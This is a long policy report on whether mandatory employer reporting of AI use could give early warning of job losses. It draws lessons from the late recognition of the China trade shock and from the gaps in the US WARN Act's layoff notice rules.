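# Mandatory company reporting of AI deployment as an early warning of job losses

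## What an early warning of AI job losses would have to detect

Several governments have adopted or proposed rules that require employers to tell the state when AI changes their staffing. A firm usually knows before anyone else that it will need fewer people. The reasoning is that if officials knew too, they could arrange retraining, income support or help with job search while the workers were still being paid. In the United States, Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counted three states in December 2026 that require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, and several bills in Congress would go further.

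The most visible measure of the problem is the number of job cuts that employers blame on AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies job-cut announcements, counted 142,393 of them in the first eleven months of 2026, which was 21 per cent of all cuts. It had counted 54,694 by the same point in 2025. These counts include only losses that employers chose to announce and explain. Displacement, meaning the loss of jobs or hours because AI or other automation now does work that people once did, can also happen without an announcement.

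Governments want the data now because they fear learning of job losses too late, and because their usual statistics are getting worse. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Senator Jim Banks complained that labour statistics too often fail to show how tasks are changing and which jobs will shrink (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026). Fewer employers answer the surveys of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and the Labor Department has asked technology companies for their own figures, although its leadership doubts that AI will cause widespread job losses (Axios, *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). Unions want compulsory reports. The New York State AFL-CIO's *Legislative Alert* (2026) supports a state bill to require them, arguing that little information exists about AI's effect on workers or on programmes such as unemployment insurance.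 Opponents of a mandate mostly do not claim that existing data suffice. Kertai's *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data* (2026) comes closest, proposing that agencies expand their present surveys and commission studies instead of putting new duties on businesses, but this concedes that the surveys need expanding. The Business Council of New York State's memorandum against the state bill, *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, calls it redundant, but mainly because the council expects a federal law to supersede it.

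### Five ways to need fewer people

An insurer with a hundred claims handlers might buy an AI system that can do a fifth of their work. It could then lay off twenty of them. It could leave posts empty when people quit or retire, which economists call attrition; with fifteen leavers a year, twenty posts would be gone in about sixteen months. It could keep everyone and cut the working week from forty hours to thirty-two. It could stop using the freelancers and agency staff who dealt with the overflow. Or it could take on a fifth more customers without hiring the twenty extra handlers it would once have needed.

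A company using AI can cut roughly the same amount of human work by laying people off or by hiring fewer of them. Only layoffs involve dismissals, and the available evidence suggests that they are the less common of the two. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that, in a survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, 4 per cent of the service firms using AI had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months. About 15 per cent had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, but about 13 per cent had hired more, so the net effect on hiring is unclear. These figures are shares of firms in one region, and layoffs at a single large firm could outweigh reduced hiring at many small ones.

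*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) summarises a smaller study with a finer breakdown of the channels. Anthropic, the AI developer, interviewed people at 58 of its US business customers. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two companies mentioned a worker whose job had been eliminated. Most of the reductions came from firms that planned to expand without the extra hires they would once have needed, and about a third came from posts left empty after a resignation. One company had cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent. Because Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, the study is weak evidence of how large these effects are, but the channels rank in the same order as in the New York survey.

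Because of that pattern, a reassuring statistic can be true and still miss the loss. Liya Palagashvili, director of the Labor Policy Project at the Mercatus Center, a think tank, testified to the Senate that about 95 per cent of firms using AI report no change in total employment. The insurer that grew by a fifth without hiring would be among them. Whether anyone was worse off depends on where the twenty people it did not hire ended up, which no report from the insurer could show.

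### Who learns of a loss, and when

A firm's managers are the first to know about job losses. They know about a layoff when they plan it, and about a job that will never be created when they cut it from the hiring budget. The payroll office finds out next, at the first pay run that differs from the last. Payroll staff can tell that someone has left or worked fewer hours, but they have no reason to know why. They also don't handle freelancers' invoices, so they can't see when freelancers lose work.

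After that, the information passes to government and becomes less complete. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) traces the routes it takes. The Labor Department publishes figures on unemployment benefit claims every week, but they include only people who file. Independent contractors are generally ineligible, and BLS estimates that in some years most unemployed people did not apply. Employers also send states quarterly records of each worker's wages, which the Census Bureau links so that researchers can follow a person from job to job. The linked records arrive four to six months late and show the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation.

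National surveys have a similar trade-off between speed and detail. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) notes that the monthly payroll survey provides employment figures by industry in under a month, whereas the main employer survey of occupations supports comparisons only over three-year periods. Neither survey records why employment changed. Beech concludes that no single source can identify when firms are shedding jobs through attrition.

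| What happens | The firm | Payroll office | Unemployment insurance | National surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff | Weeks or months ahead | Last pay date | Weekly claims, if the worker files | Within a month or so |
| Post left empty | On deciding not to refill it | A leaver with no successor | Rarely a claim; a smaller workforce in the quarterly records | Hires and departures by industry |
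| Fewer hours | When setting schedules | Next pay run | Lower quarterly pay, usually with no record of hours | Partly, through households |
| Contractor dropped | When ending the contract | Nothing | Usually nothing | Households only |
| Job never created | In the hiring plan | Nothing | Nothing | At most, fewer openings |

For the kinds of job loss in the bottom two rows, the firm is almost the only party with any information, which is the best argument for making firms report.

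### Leading and lagging signals

A leading signal changes before job losses occur, and the interval between the two is its lead time. A lagging signal changes after the losses, as benefit claims do by definition. A fall in hiring can be either, because it may warn people already doing that work before they lose their jobs, but it comes too late for the graduates who would have been hired.

Salesforce, the US business software company, is an example with known dates. It built its own AI system, so the date it started using the system has to replace the purchase date.

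- October 2024: Salesforce adds Agentforce, its AI agent, to its customer help site, according to Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025).
- About April 2025: the agent has handled more than 500,000 conversations and is resolving over 84 per cent of the questions that reach it.
- September 2025: the chief executive, Marc Benioff, says that AI has allowed the company to cut 4,000 support jobs. In a statement to Fox Business' *Salesforce cuts 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO says*, the company adds that it no longer needs to refill support engineers' posts and has redeployed hundreds of staff.
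- 2 September 2025: Salesforce files a layoff notice in California for 262 workers, on the dates that Layoff Tracker takes from state records.
- 3 November 2025: those workers leave, and can begin to claim unemployment benefits.
- Between the end of April and the end of June 2026: linked wage records for the last quarter of 2025 reach researchers, at the usual delay.

The 262 workers in the notice are different people from the 4,000 in support. Salesforce Ben (2025), a news site about the company, broke the notice down into 161 workers in technology and product, 97 in general administration and four in sales. The official warning therefore came eleven months after deployment, gave 62 days' notice and listed no one under customer support. Anyone watching for the loss of support jobs would have learned of it from an interview with the chief executive. The deployment date is also uncertain,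 because the company later said it had deployed its AI help site at the start of 2025.

A warning triggered by deployment would have given far more time, but it would also have flagged a great many firms where job losses did not follow. In the New York survey, 61 per cent of service firms used AI, and only one in 25 of those had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months. Some of the others may do so later. Kertai argues that AI changes tasks and workflows before headcount, which makes changes in tasks a natural leading signal. But those changes may not lead to job losses, since an employee who spends less time on first drafts may simply write more reports.

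### Four kinds of reporting rule

Reporting rules differ mainly in what triggers a report. A layoff notice tells workers and local officials, usually 60 days ahead, that a mass layoff or closure is coming. A 1988 federal law requires larger US employers to give one, known as a WARN notice. A cause question requires the employer to state in that notice what part AI played in the decision. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* describes a law of this kind that California's governor signed in September 2026. A regular staffing return requires a firm to report at fixed intervals how AI has affected its workforce. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law*, a bill, would require this by 1 March each year from publicly traded firms and firms with more than fifty people. A deployment report states what AI a firm has put to work, on which tasks and since when, whether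 or not any job has changed. JD Supra's *Pumping the Brakes* describes a New York bill that would require employers with a hundred or more staff in the state to assess an AI system before deploying it and send the result to the labour department.

A cause question on Salesforce's San Francisco notice would have revealed nothing about support jobs, since the notice listed none. A quarterly return might have revealed more. One federal bill would require firms to count the posts they decided not to refill because of AI. The Labor Department would have to publish the data within 60 days of the quarter's end, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). If Salesforce stopped refilling support posts in the first quarter of 2025, those posts would have entered the published totals by 30 May, three months before Benioff spoke.

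Those totals would not have helped a support engineer decide whether to start looking for work. The rules differ in whom they serve. An employer owes notice to particular workers, must deliver it before the date it names, and can face a penalty for sending it late. Statistical reporting serves officials and researchers, who can work with a sample, anonymous records, and a fair amount of error as long as the error stays consistent over time. The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection* compares federal bills that would make reporting mandatory with one that would make it voluntary. Under the voluntary bill, the Labor Department would pool and anonymise whatever firms send in. That would protect the firms' secrets, but no worker could learn from the result that their own job was at risk.

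### Six tests of a warning

The first requirement is *lead time*, and how much is needed depends on the response to the warning. Sixty days is long enough for job advisers to visit a site but far too short to train a bookkeeper as a nurse.

*Coverage* means which of the five channels a rule catches, and for which workers. Beech points out that WARN notices leave out remote workers, smaller employers and independent contractors. Deployment reports would miss any AI use that managers don't know about. Kertai observes that employees often start using public AI tools before their employer has introduced any.

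The most serious doubts concern *attribution*, which means determining how much of a staffing change AI caused. The Congressional Research Service notes that an employer may exaggerate AI's role to look innovative, or play it down to avoid trouble with staff or a tax on automation. Honest employers can also be wrong. If the insurer never buys an AI system and lays off staff after losing customers to a cheaper rival that has one, AI caused the layoffs, but managers would truthfully attribute them to falling sales. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six federal bills by the research institute GovAI, treats it as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. The Business Council of New York State calls the task operationally impossible. Palagashvili told senators that part of the hiring slowdown among young workers may have begun before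 the major generative AI models came out, which gives the sceptics some support.

A warning needs *detail by place and occupation* to be usable. A county training office cannot tell from a national fall in insurance employment whether claims handlers, sales agents or no one in its area will need retraining. Figures from the monthly payroll survey are available in under a month, but they are not broken down by occupation.

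Firms must pay to keep the records, and agencies must pay to check them. The cost is a greater burden for a company of fifty-one people than for Salesforce. Requiring reports from only a sample of firms would reduce the cost and still produce useful statistics, but workers whose employers were not in the sample would get no warning.

The last test of an early warning is whether anyone acts on it. WARN notices already go to state and local governments so that they can offer support services, but states do not pass the notices on to the federal government, which has no national file of them. The Business Council complains that New York's bill would require employers to file a detailed report every year while offering "no tangible path to workforce development". The council has its own reasons for opposing the bill, but its objection is fair, because even an early report does not work as a warning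 unless it leads to a training place, a benefit or a visit from an adviser.

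## Why the job losses from Chinese imports were recognised late

Between 1991 and 2007, annual US imports from China rose from $26 billion to $330 billion, adjusted for inflation, and many American factories that made the same goods shrank or closed. The resulting job losses, which economists call the China shock, were concentrated in certain places and continued from the 1990s to about 2011. Officials had monthly figures for imports and factory jobs throughout, but economists did not show convincingly how much the imports had harmed particular places until 2012, when most of the damage was done. The case is relevant to AI reporting because the argument for a mandate assumes that officials with better data would act sooner.

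### What could be known, and when

In October 2000 Congress voted to give China permanent normal trade relations, which took effect when China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001. The vote did not lower any tariff, but Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, explain that it removed a risk for companies moving production to China. US tariffs on Chinese goods were already low, averaging 4 per cent in 1999, but the president had to renew the low rates every year and Congress could refuse, which would have raised the average to 37 per cent. US manufacturing employment, which had stayed near 18 million since 1965, fell by 18 per cent between March 2001 and March 2007.

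At least one group immediately connected job losses to trade with China. A federal commission on the trade deficit hired academics to study the effect on jobs, and they delivered *Impact of U.S.-China Trade Relations on Workers, Wages, and Employment* (Bronfenbrenner, Burke and colleagues, 2001) in June 2001. They found that no government body was responsible for collecting data on companies moving production abroad, so they gathered news stories about the moves. In the seven months after the vote, more than eighty companies announced moves to China, and the pace rose from two a month to nineteen. The researchers estimated that these moves eliminated up to 34,900 jobs, and thought they had found fewer than half of the moves. Using the trade deficit, they estimated the total loss since 1992 at up to 760,000 jobs.

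The team's main recommendation was to require companies to tell the government whenever they shifted production abroad, including what the product was, how many jobs would be lost and where the work would be done. The idea behind today's AI bills is therefore at least twenty-five years old. Nine years after that recommendation, Levine (2010), in *Unemployment Through Layoffs and Offshore Outsourcing*, told Congress that no database came close to a complete count of workers who had lost their jobs because work moved abroad.

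| Fact | When someone could have known it | When someone established it |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from China were surging | Month by month, from customs records | At the time |
| Factories were shedding jobs | Within about a month, from the payroll survey | At the time |
| Companies were moving production to China | On announcement; no official count | June 2001, from news reports |
| Areas that competed with Chinese goods were losing more factory jobs | Early 2000s, after the 2000 census | 2012 |
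| Industries that lost the tariff threat were shrinking faster | A few years after 2001 | December 2012 |

### Joining imports to places

The method that finally settled much of the argument needs little more than division. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, split the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. They then assigned each zone a share of the growth in Chinese imports, according to what its factories made:

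Exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

Lᵢⱼ is the number of people in area *i* who work in industry *j*, Lⱼ is the number who work in that industry nationally, and Lᵢ is the total number employed in the area, all at the start of the period. ΔMⱼ is the rise in US imports of that industry's goods from China. The sum runs over all manufacturing industries, and the result is in dollars of new imports per local worker.

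Two towns can look identical in a table of total manufacturing employment but differ greatly in their exposure to Chinese imports, measured as each town's share of the rise in imports divided by its number of workers. Suppose each town has 50,000 workers, of whom 4,500 work in factories. In the first town, 4,000 make furniture and 500 make toys, which is 2 per cent of the national workforce in each industry. If imports from China rise by $5 billion for furniture and $2.5 billion for toys, the town's share is $150 million, or $3,000 per worker. In the second town, all 4,500 make cement and are a tenth of the national cement workforce. If cement imports from China rise by $10 million, that town's share is $1 million, or $20 per worker.

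Exposure to imports doesn't by itself show that they caused job losses. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports may rise while domestic furniture makers also do well, and the imports will look harmless. Autor and his co-authors therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, to predict the growth in US imports. A surge in all of those markets probably comes from China's factories getting better and cheaper. With this correction, they estimated that every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people employed in factories by about 0.6 percentage points. Without it, the estimate was less than a third as large.

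The corrected figure implies a fall about 1.8 percentage points greater in the furniture town than in the cement town, or roughly 1,250 factory jobs if each has 70,000 people of working age. The study also found little sign that the exposed areas were already declining in the 1970s or 1980s.

Pierce and Schott compared industries instead of places. For each industry, they measured the gap between the tariff China paid and the tariff it would have paid if Congress had refused a renewal. Most of the variation in that gap came from tariffs set in 1930, which could not have been a response to the state of manufacturing in 2001. Industries with larger gaps lost more jobs after the vote but not before it, and the same industries in the European Union, where policy had not changed, showed no such pattern. On average, manufacturing employment ended up about 14 per cent lower than in a hypothetical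 industry with no gap. Pierce and Schott posted a draft on 30 December 2012, some months after Autor and colleagues circulated theirs.

### How many jobs, and what critics dispute

Autor and his colleagues estimated that Chinese competition eliminated 1.53 million factory jobs between 1990 and 2007. These losses account for about 21 per cent of the decline in the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, leaving nearly four-fifths to other causes. The estimate is cautious because it counts only the import growth that they could trace to China's rising productivity and lower trade costs. Counting all import growth raises the figure from 21 to 44 per cent.

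*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) extended the count to 2011 and included job losses beyond the factories that competed directly with Chinese imports. It estimated that direct competition would have eliminated 560,000 fewer factory jobs if Chinese competition had stopped growing in 1999. A furniture factory that closes also stops buying timber and haulage, and including suppliers raised the estimate to 985,000 jobs in factories and 1.98 million in the economy as a whole. Comparing local areas instead, which also captures jobs lost in shops when laid-off workers spend less, gave an estimate of 2.4 million.

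Critics dispute the national total more than the local damage. The Chazen Institute's *The Effects of Trading with China*, a research brief from Columbia Business School, accepts that direct competition cost manufacturing jobs, but argues that most studies leave out the American firms that buy cheaper Chinese parts and expand as a result. When it includes those firms, it finds that trade with China raises employment by a net 1.27 per cent a year and increases real wages for three-quarters of workers. Acemoglu and his co-authors had looked for effects on industries whose suppliers faced Chinese competition, but their estimates were imprecise and changed sign from one version to the next, and this part of the dispute remains open. Even on the critics' figures, a quarter of workers did not gain in real wages, and a warning system is meant to help workers like them.

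It is also hard to estimate national job losses by adding up local comparisons. The method shows that the furniture town did worse than the cement town, but this doesn't show that the country lost jobs, because some of the work might have gone to other American towns. Autor and his colleagues acknowledge that their national figure assumes an absolute loss, and defend the assumption by noting that US imports from China grew far more than US exports to China.

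The other explanation is technology. Pierce and Schott note that the real value of manufacturing output, net of materials, kept growing after 2000 while employment fell sharply, which is the pattern automation would produce. But they also found that surviving plants that were more exposed to the tariff change came to use more machinery per worker. If a factory automates to survive Chinese competition, trade and technology have both caused the job losses, and a form that allows only one cause can't record that properly. Employers reporting on AI will have the same difficulty.

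### What employers told the government

For most of this period, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states asked employers why they were laying people off, through the Mass Layoff Statistics programme. When fifty or more people from one workplace filed unemployment claims within five weeks, state officials contacted the employer about a month later. If the layoff had lasted more than thirty days, they recorded its size and the reason. The possible reasons included import competition, overseas relocation and automation.

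Employers seldom blamed mass layoffs on overseas relocation or import competition. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in the Fourth Quarter of 2003* (2004), they attributed 13,013 of the 1,452,427 job losses recorded in 2003 to overseas relocation, or 0.9 per cent. In the last quarter, they attributed 5,295 of 359,085 to import competition, or 1.5 per cent, and gave no reason for more than four times as many. The Bureau withheld the automation figures because they did not meet its disclosure standards, which usually means that very few employers were involved. The most common reason was the end of seasonal work, at 36 per cent for the year, followed by company restructuring at 21 per cent.

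Those totals made trade look unimportant, partly because they counted farm workers laid off at the end of the harvest alongside machinists whose plant had shut. In the same release, import competition was the most common reason for permanent factory closures, at 19 per cent. The reasons employers gave also helped identify who would need help. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2003* (2004) shows that people who lost their jobs to overseas relocation or automation were among those who stayed unemployed longest.

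A rough comparison shows how much the programme may have missed. If layoffs blamed on import competition ran all year at the rate of the second half of 2003, employers attributed about 38,000 job losses that year to imports or overseas relocation. Autor and colleagues' cautious estimate for 2000 to 2007 works out at about 140,000 factory jobs a year, nearly four times as many. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts layoffs and the second measures a net fall in employment. The programme left out layoffs of fewer than fifty people and posts that factories never refilled. Some employers probably also gave reasons that were true but incomplete, such as a lack of orders when their main customer had moved to China.

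In 2004 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began asking employers whether a layoff involved moving work elsewhere. Its *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2007* (2009) attributes 11,856 of about 967,000 job losses to work that went abroad. For more than a quarter of all relocations, domestic or foreign, employers could not say how many of the job losses were due to the move. Levine reported a similar count for 2009, 10,378 workers, and warned that the series probably understated offshoring, especially of white-collar work, because it left out layoffs of fewer than fifty workers.

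The programme, the only regular federal count of employers' reasons for mass layoffs, shut down in 2013, about two months after Pierce and Schott posted their draft. It closed because of automatic budget cuts that took effect on 1 March, not because of its quality. *BLS 2013 Sequestration Information* (2013) lists it among three programmes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) eliminated to help save more than $30 million. Stewart (2013), in *The Epistemic Sequester*, objected that the cuts would damage the country's ability to measure its own competitiveness. BLS had also stopped the programme in November 1992 for lack of money, and resumed collecting data in April 1995. It announced another closure when funding ran out at the end of 2002, but money arrived in time for the 2003 figures to appear.

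### Where recognition failed

The failure to link existing data best explains why the job losses from Chinese imports were recognised late. There is also some evidence that necessary data did not exist, that national averages hid the local damage, that economists expected workers to adjust quickly, and that officials knew about the losses but did nothing.

Bronfenbrenner's team complained, correctly, that records of which companies were moving were missing, but the later research did not need them. Autor and his co-authors used trade statistics by product, county employment by industry, and the census. When they ran their basic comparison on the 1990s alone, the effect was at least as large as in the 2000s, so a researcher with the 2000 census could probably have found it around 2003. Part of the answer appeared in 2006, when Bernard, Jensen and Schott showed that plants facing more competition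 from low-wage countries grew more slowly and closed more often. But their data stopped in 1997, before the steepest part of the surge in imports, and followed plants rather than local areas.

The early job losses were easy to overlook in national figures. Manufacturing employment was 17.0 million in 1991 and 17.1 million in 2000, by the count Acemoglu and colleagues use, and unemployment had fallen to 4 per cent. Yet Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition had already eliminated 548,000 factory jobs by then, a loss offset by growth elsewhere in manufacturing. After 2001 the national fall was obvious, but people could easily attribute it to a recession and the collapse of the technology boom.

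Few economists tried the comparison, partly because of what they expected to find. In the simplest trade models everyone who wants work finds it, so imports can change wages and the mix of jobs but not the number of people employed. Research on trade and labour had therefore concentrated on wages. An early report by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, objected to the assumption of full employment. Economists' expectations had some basis, because poor countries supplied only 9 per cent of US manufactured imports in 1991 and earlier work had found modest effects. But studies going back to 1986 had shown that people move slowly out of areas that lose jobs, and few economists applied that finding to trade. Acemoglu and his colleagues still called it surprising that they found no robust sign of other local industries taking on the lost workers.

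The case against officials is weaker, though they did have a warning. When a Wisconsin footwear company laid off 200 people soon after the China vote, the local congressman, who had voted for it, said there was "absolutely no correlation" between the layoffs and the vote. The US-China Business Council called union forecasts of job losses baseless, whatever the number. The evidence available in 2001 made it hard to prove either of them wrong. Bronfenbrenner's team had put the loss since 1992 at up to 760,000 jobs, about two-fifths above the 548,000 that Autor and colleagues later estimated for factories alone in the 1990s. That is fairly close for a preliminary calculation, but nobody could have known this in 2001.

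### Customs records and the missing record of AI

Importers must declare the product code, value and date of each shipment, whether or not they expect it to cause job losses. Customs officials can check the declaration against the goods. An insurer that starts using AI to assess claims files no comparable declaration for officials to check.

Half of the exposure formula can already be calculated for AI. Official surveys give a reasonable idea of how many claims handlers work in each area, which supplies the local shares. The missing part is ΔM, the amount of AI that has gone into handling claims. *The China Syndrome* had the same gap for automation. It measured trade in dollars of imports, but for automation it had to use the share of local jobs made up of routine tasks, which measures how easily computers could take over the work, not whether they had. Spending on AI would be a poor substitute,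 because the same cheap subscription might save one employee ten minutes a week and replace most of another's job.

Customs officials kept excellent records of Chinese imports for two decades before anyone used them to show which places were losing jobs. Trade in goods may also be the wrong comparison for AI. Levine was particularly concerned about accounting clerks and radiologists, whose work can go abroad over an internet connection without passing through customs. That kind of offshoring resembles AI much more closely than furniture imports do, and economists studied it using surveys of workers. Liu and Trefler, in a 2008 study that Autor and his colleagues cite, found that sending service work to China and India had minimal effects on American workers between 1996 and 2006. Such effects can therefore be studied without a border record, but it is harder to tell whether they are small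 or just poorly measured.

Even a complete log of AI use would not show whether AI caused job losses. Fast-growing companies may be the first to buy AI, just as a furniture boom can increase imports while domestic factories are busy. A simple comparison would then show AI users hiring as many people as other companies, which would hide the losses. Autor and his colleagues corrected for this problem using data on Chinese imports to eight other countries, and the correction more than tripled their estimate. Researchers would need something similar for AI, perhaps the dates on which new models made a particular task possible. Deployment reports would make such a study feasible if they gave the task and the starting date.

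### Whether better data would have changed policy

Better data would have made the losses harder to dismiss. A credible official estimate in 2003, with a list of the most exposed areas, would have left years to send help before the worst was over. But it probably would not have reversed the decision on trade. As early as 1993, the chief executives of 340 companies, including General Motors and IBM, had written to President Clinton to complain about the annual threat to China's tariff status. Members of Congress who voted to end that threat were weighing exports, investment and relations with China as well as factory jobs. By the time the evidence was strong, the focus of the argument had changed. The American Enterprise Institute (2025) describes the dispute over the China shock as underlying the current argument about tariffs, which is mostly about bringing factory jobs back and much less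 about the people who lost them.

Public money reached the affected areas, mostly without anyone having planned it. Autor and his colleagues found that federal disability payments per person rose more than thirty times as much, in dollars, as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress had created for workers displaced by trade. Many people who go onto disability benefits stay on them until they retire or die. Spending could rise without officials recognising the China shock, because people who had lost their jobs applied for whatever benefits were available.

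Local employment figures can also mislead officials about recovery. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, followed individual workers through linked employment records from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, total employment in the exposed areas more than recovered, although the share of residents in work stayed low. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education and retail, and went largely to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Few former factory workers moved into them. Most stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings. An official who tracked only the number of jobs in those areas would have concluded in the 2010s that the problem was over.

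## How advance notice of mass layoffs works and what it misses

The federal *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* took effect in February 1989, so large American employers had to give WARN notices throughout the China shock. New York and California now include questions about AI in WARN notices, but those questions cover only layoffs large enough to require a notice.

### Who must give notice, and when

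The Act covers businesses with at least 100 employees, not counting anyone who averages under 20 hours a week or who has worked there for fewer than six of the past twelve months. A business also qualifies if 100 employees of any kind together work at least 4,000 hours a week. In the early 2000s, fewer than 2 per cent of employers were that large, but they employed 64 per cent of the labour force, according to *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress.

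The employer then counts the jobs lost at a single site within 30 days. If it is closing the site or a whole unit within it, it must give notice when at least 50 people lose their jobs. Otherwise, it must give notice only when it lays off at least 500 people, or at least 50 who make up at least 33 per cent of the site's staff. A company with 2,000 people at one site can therefore lay off 499 of them without giving notice.

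The definition of a lost job excludes even more. A job counts as lost if the employer dismisses someone without cause, lays them off for more than six months, or cuts their hours by more than half for six months, but not if they resign or retire. The insurer that needs twenty fewer claims handlers could therefore use any of its five methods without having to give notice. Twenty layoffs are below the threshold of fifty, the shorter week cuts hours by only a fifth, and the Act does not count empty posts, freelancers or jobs never created.

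An employer planning large enough cuts must give written notice 60 days before laying anyone off. Notice goes to the workers' union or, if they have none, to each affected worker. The employer must also notify the state office that arranges help after layoffs and the chief elected official of the local government.

Some employers may give less than 60 days' notice. A company that is trying to raise money to keep a site open can delay notice if it reasonably believes that news of a closure would stop it from getting the money. The Act also makes exceptions for natural disasters and for business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably have foreseen. Employers use the exception for unforeseen circumstances most. An employer would struggle to argue that its own AI project was unforeseeable, but a firm that suddenly lost its main customer to a rival using AI might qualify.

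An employer that breaks the rules owes each worker back pay and benefits for every day of missing notice, up to 60 days. Courts have disagreed about whether to count working days or calendar days. For someone earning $240 a day and given no notice, most of the appeals courts that had ruled by 2003 would have awarded about 42 working days' pay, or $10,080, while one would have awarded 60 calendar days' pay, or $14,400. The employer can also owe the local government up to $500 a day, but avoids that penalty by paying the workers within three weeks. Courts cannot stop the layoff. An employer that gives no notice therefore pays roughly what it would have paid in wages for 60 more days, and usually only if the workers sue.

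California and New York have both passed stricter laws. *SB 951* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) sets out California's existing rules, and *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes New York's.

| | Federal | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of employer | 100, excluding part-timers | 75, including part-timers | 50 full-time in the state |
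| Layoff within 30 days | 50 if a third of the site; otherwise 500 | 50, whatever the share | 25 if a third of the site; otherwise 250 |
| Closing | 50 jobs within 30 days | Any closing of a covered site | 25 jobs within 30 days |
| Length of notice | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Maximum back pay | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |

Salesforce gave notice of 262 layoffs in 2025, probably because California has no one-third rule. Federal law requires notice of that many layoffs only at a site with fewer than about 800 staff, and Salesforce's San Francisco headquarters is much larger.

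### Ninety job cuts, five ways

Suppose an insurer with 240 full-time staff lays off 90 of them. Whether federal law requires advance notice depends on where those 90 people work and how quickly the company lays them off.

| How the insurer makes the cuts | What counts towards the threshold | Federal notice? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 at its only office on 1 January | 90 people, 37.5 per cent of the site | Yes |
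| 30 at that office on the first of January, February and March | 90 people within 90 days | Yes, unless the causes are separate |
| 30 at that office on the first of January, March and May | At most 60 people within 90 days, under a third of the site | No |
| 30 at each of three offices of 80 on 1 January | 30 people per site | No |
| 90 of 240 remote staff on 1 January | Depends on which site they belong to | Unclear |

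The monthly layoffs need notice because an employer must add together all the groups laid off at one site within any 90 days when each group is too small to need notice on its own. The only exception is if the employer shows that the layoffs had separate and distinct causes and were not an attempt to evade the Act. Lawyers told GAO that some employers spread layoffs out to stay under the threshold. But a company that brought in AI one department at a time could lay people off in January, March and May without trying to evade the Act.

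The adding-up rule also has an odd gap that can leave workers without notice because a later layoff was larger. In GAO's example, a company with 150 employees lays off 20 people, then another 20, then 60, all within 90 days. The group of 60 is large enough to require notice by itself, so the employer does not have to add the earlier groups to it, and those 40 people are owed no notice. If the company had laid off three groups of 20 instead, all 60 people would have been owed notice.

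If all three offices were in New York, the state's lower threshold would cover the cuts, because the 30 people cut at each office are more than 25 and more than a third of its staff. California's threshold of 50 would not cover them.

It is hard to decide what counts as a remote worker's site. In *Bader v. Northern Line Layers* (Tashima, 2007), a federal appeals court ruled that construction workers spread across several projects belonged to the places where they worked, not to company headquarters. If a court applied the same reasoning to 90 laid-off employees who worked from home, it might find 90 sites with one layoff each. It could instead assign them all to the office that managed them, which would make notice compulsory.

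### How often employers give notice

No federal agency enforces the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains that the Labor Department can write regulations and offer guidance, but workers must sue to collect what an employer owes them. Nobody routinely counts the notices that employers should have given, so GAO had to work out the number itself.

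Its auditors started with the 8,350 closings and mass layoffs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Mass Layoff Statistics programme recorded in 2001. They applied the Act's thresholds to each event, collected the year's notices from every state, and had the Bureau match the two sets of records. Of these events, 1,974, or 24 per cent, appeared to require notice. The share was 82 per cent for closings and 13 per cent for layoffs at sites that stayed open. The one-third rule alone exempted 45 per cent of those layoffs, in which about 415,000 people lost their jobs.

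Employers gave notice of 717 of the 1,974 events. From a sample of 600 notices, GAO estimated that 68 per cent arrived at least 60 days ahead and 7 per cent arrived after the layoff. If the same proportions hold for the 717, employers gave at least 60 days' notice of about 490 events, or 6 per cent of all the closings and mass layoffs that year.

GAO may have understated compliance. The Bureau's records showed who had claimed unemployment benefits but not whether a layoff met the Act's definitions, and any notice that the Bureau failed to match would have appeared to be missing. Employers also filed 5,349 notices in 2001, far more than the Act appeared to require, so many were evidently giving notice when they were unsure whether they had to. But GAO's earlier *Dislocated Workers* (1993) also reports that about half the employers surveyed gave no notice.

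Some employers give workers money in place of the 60 days' notice, or offer severance pay to those who sign away their rights under the Act. Workers may be no worse off financially, but state officials are less likely to find out in time to send help. Employers also worry that people will leave early or sabotage the business once they know about the layoffs. Of 23 employers GAO interviewed who had given notice, 17 said that some staff resigned afterwards, but only two described this as a hardship. Two of the 23 experienced sabotage.

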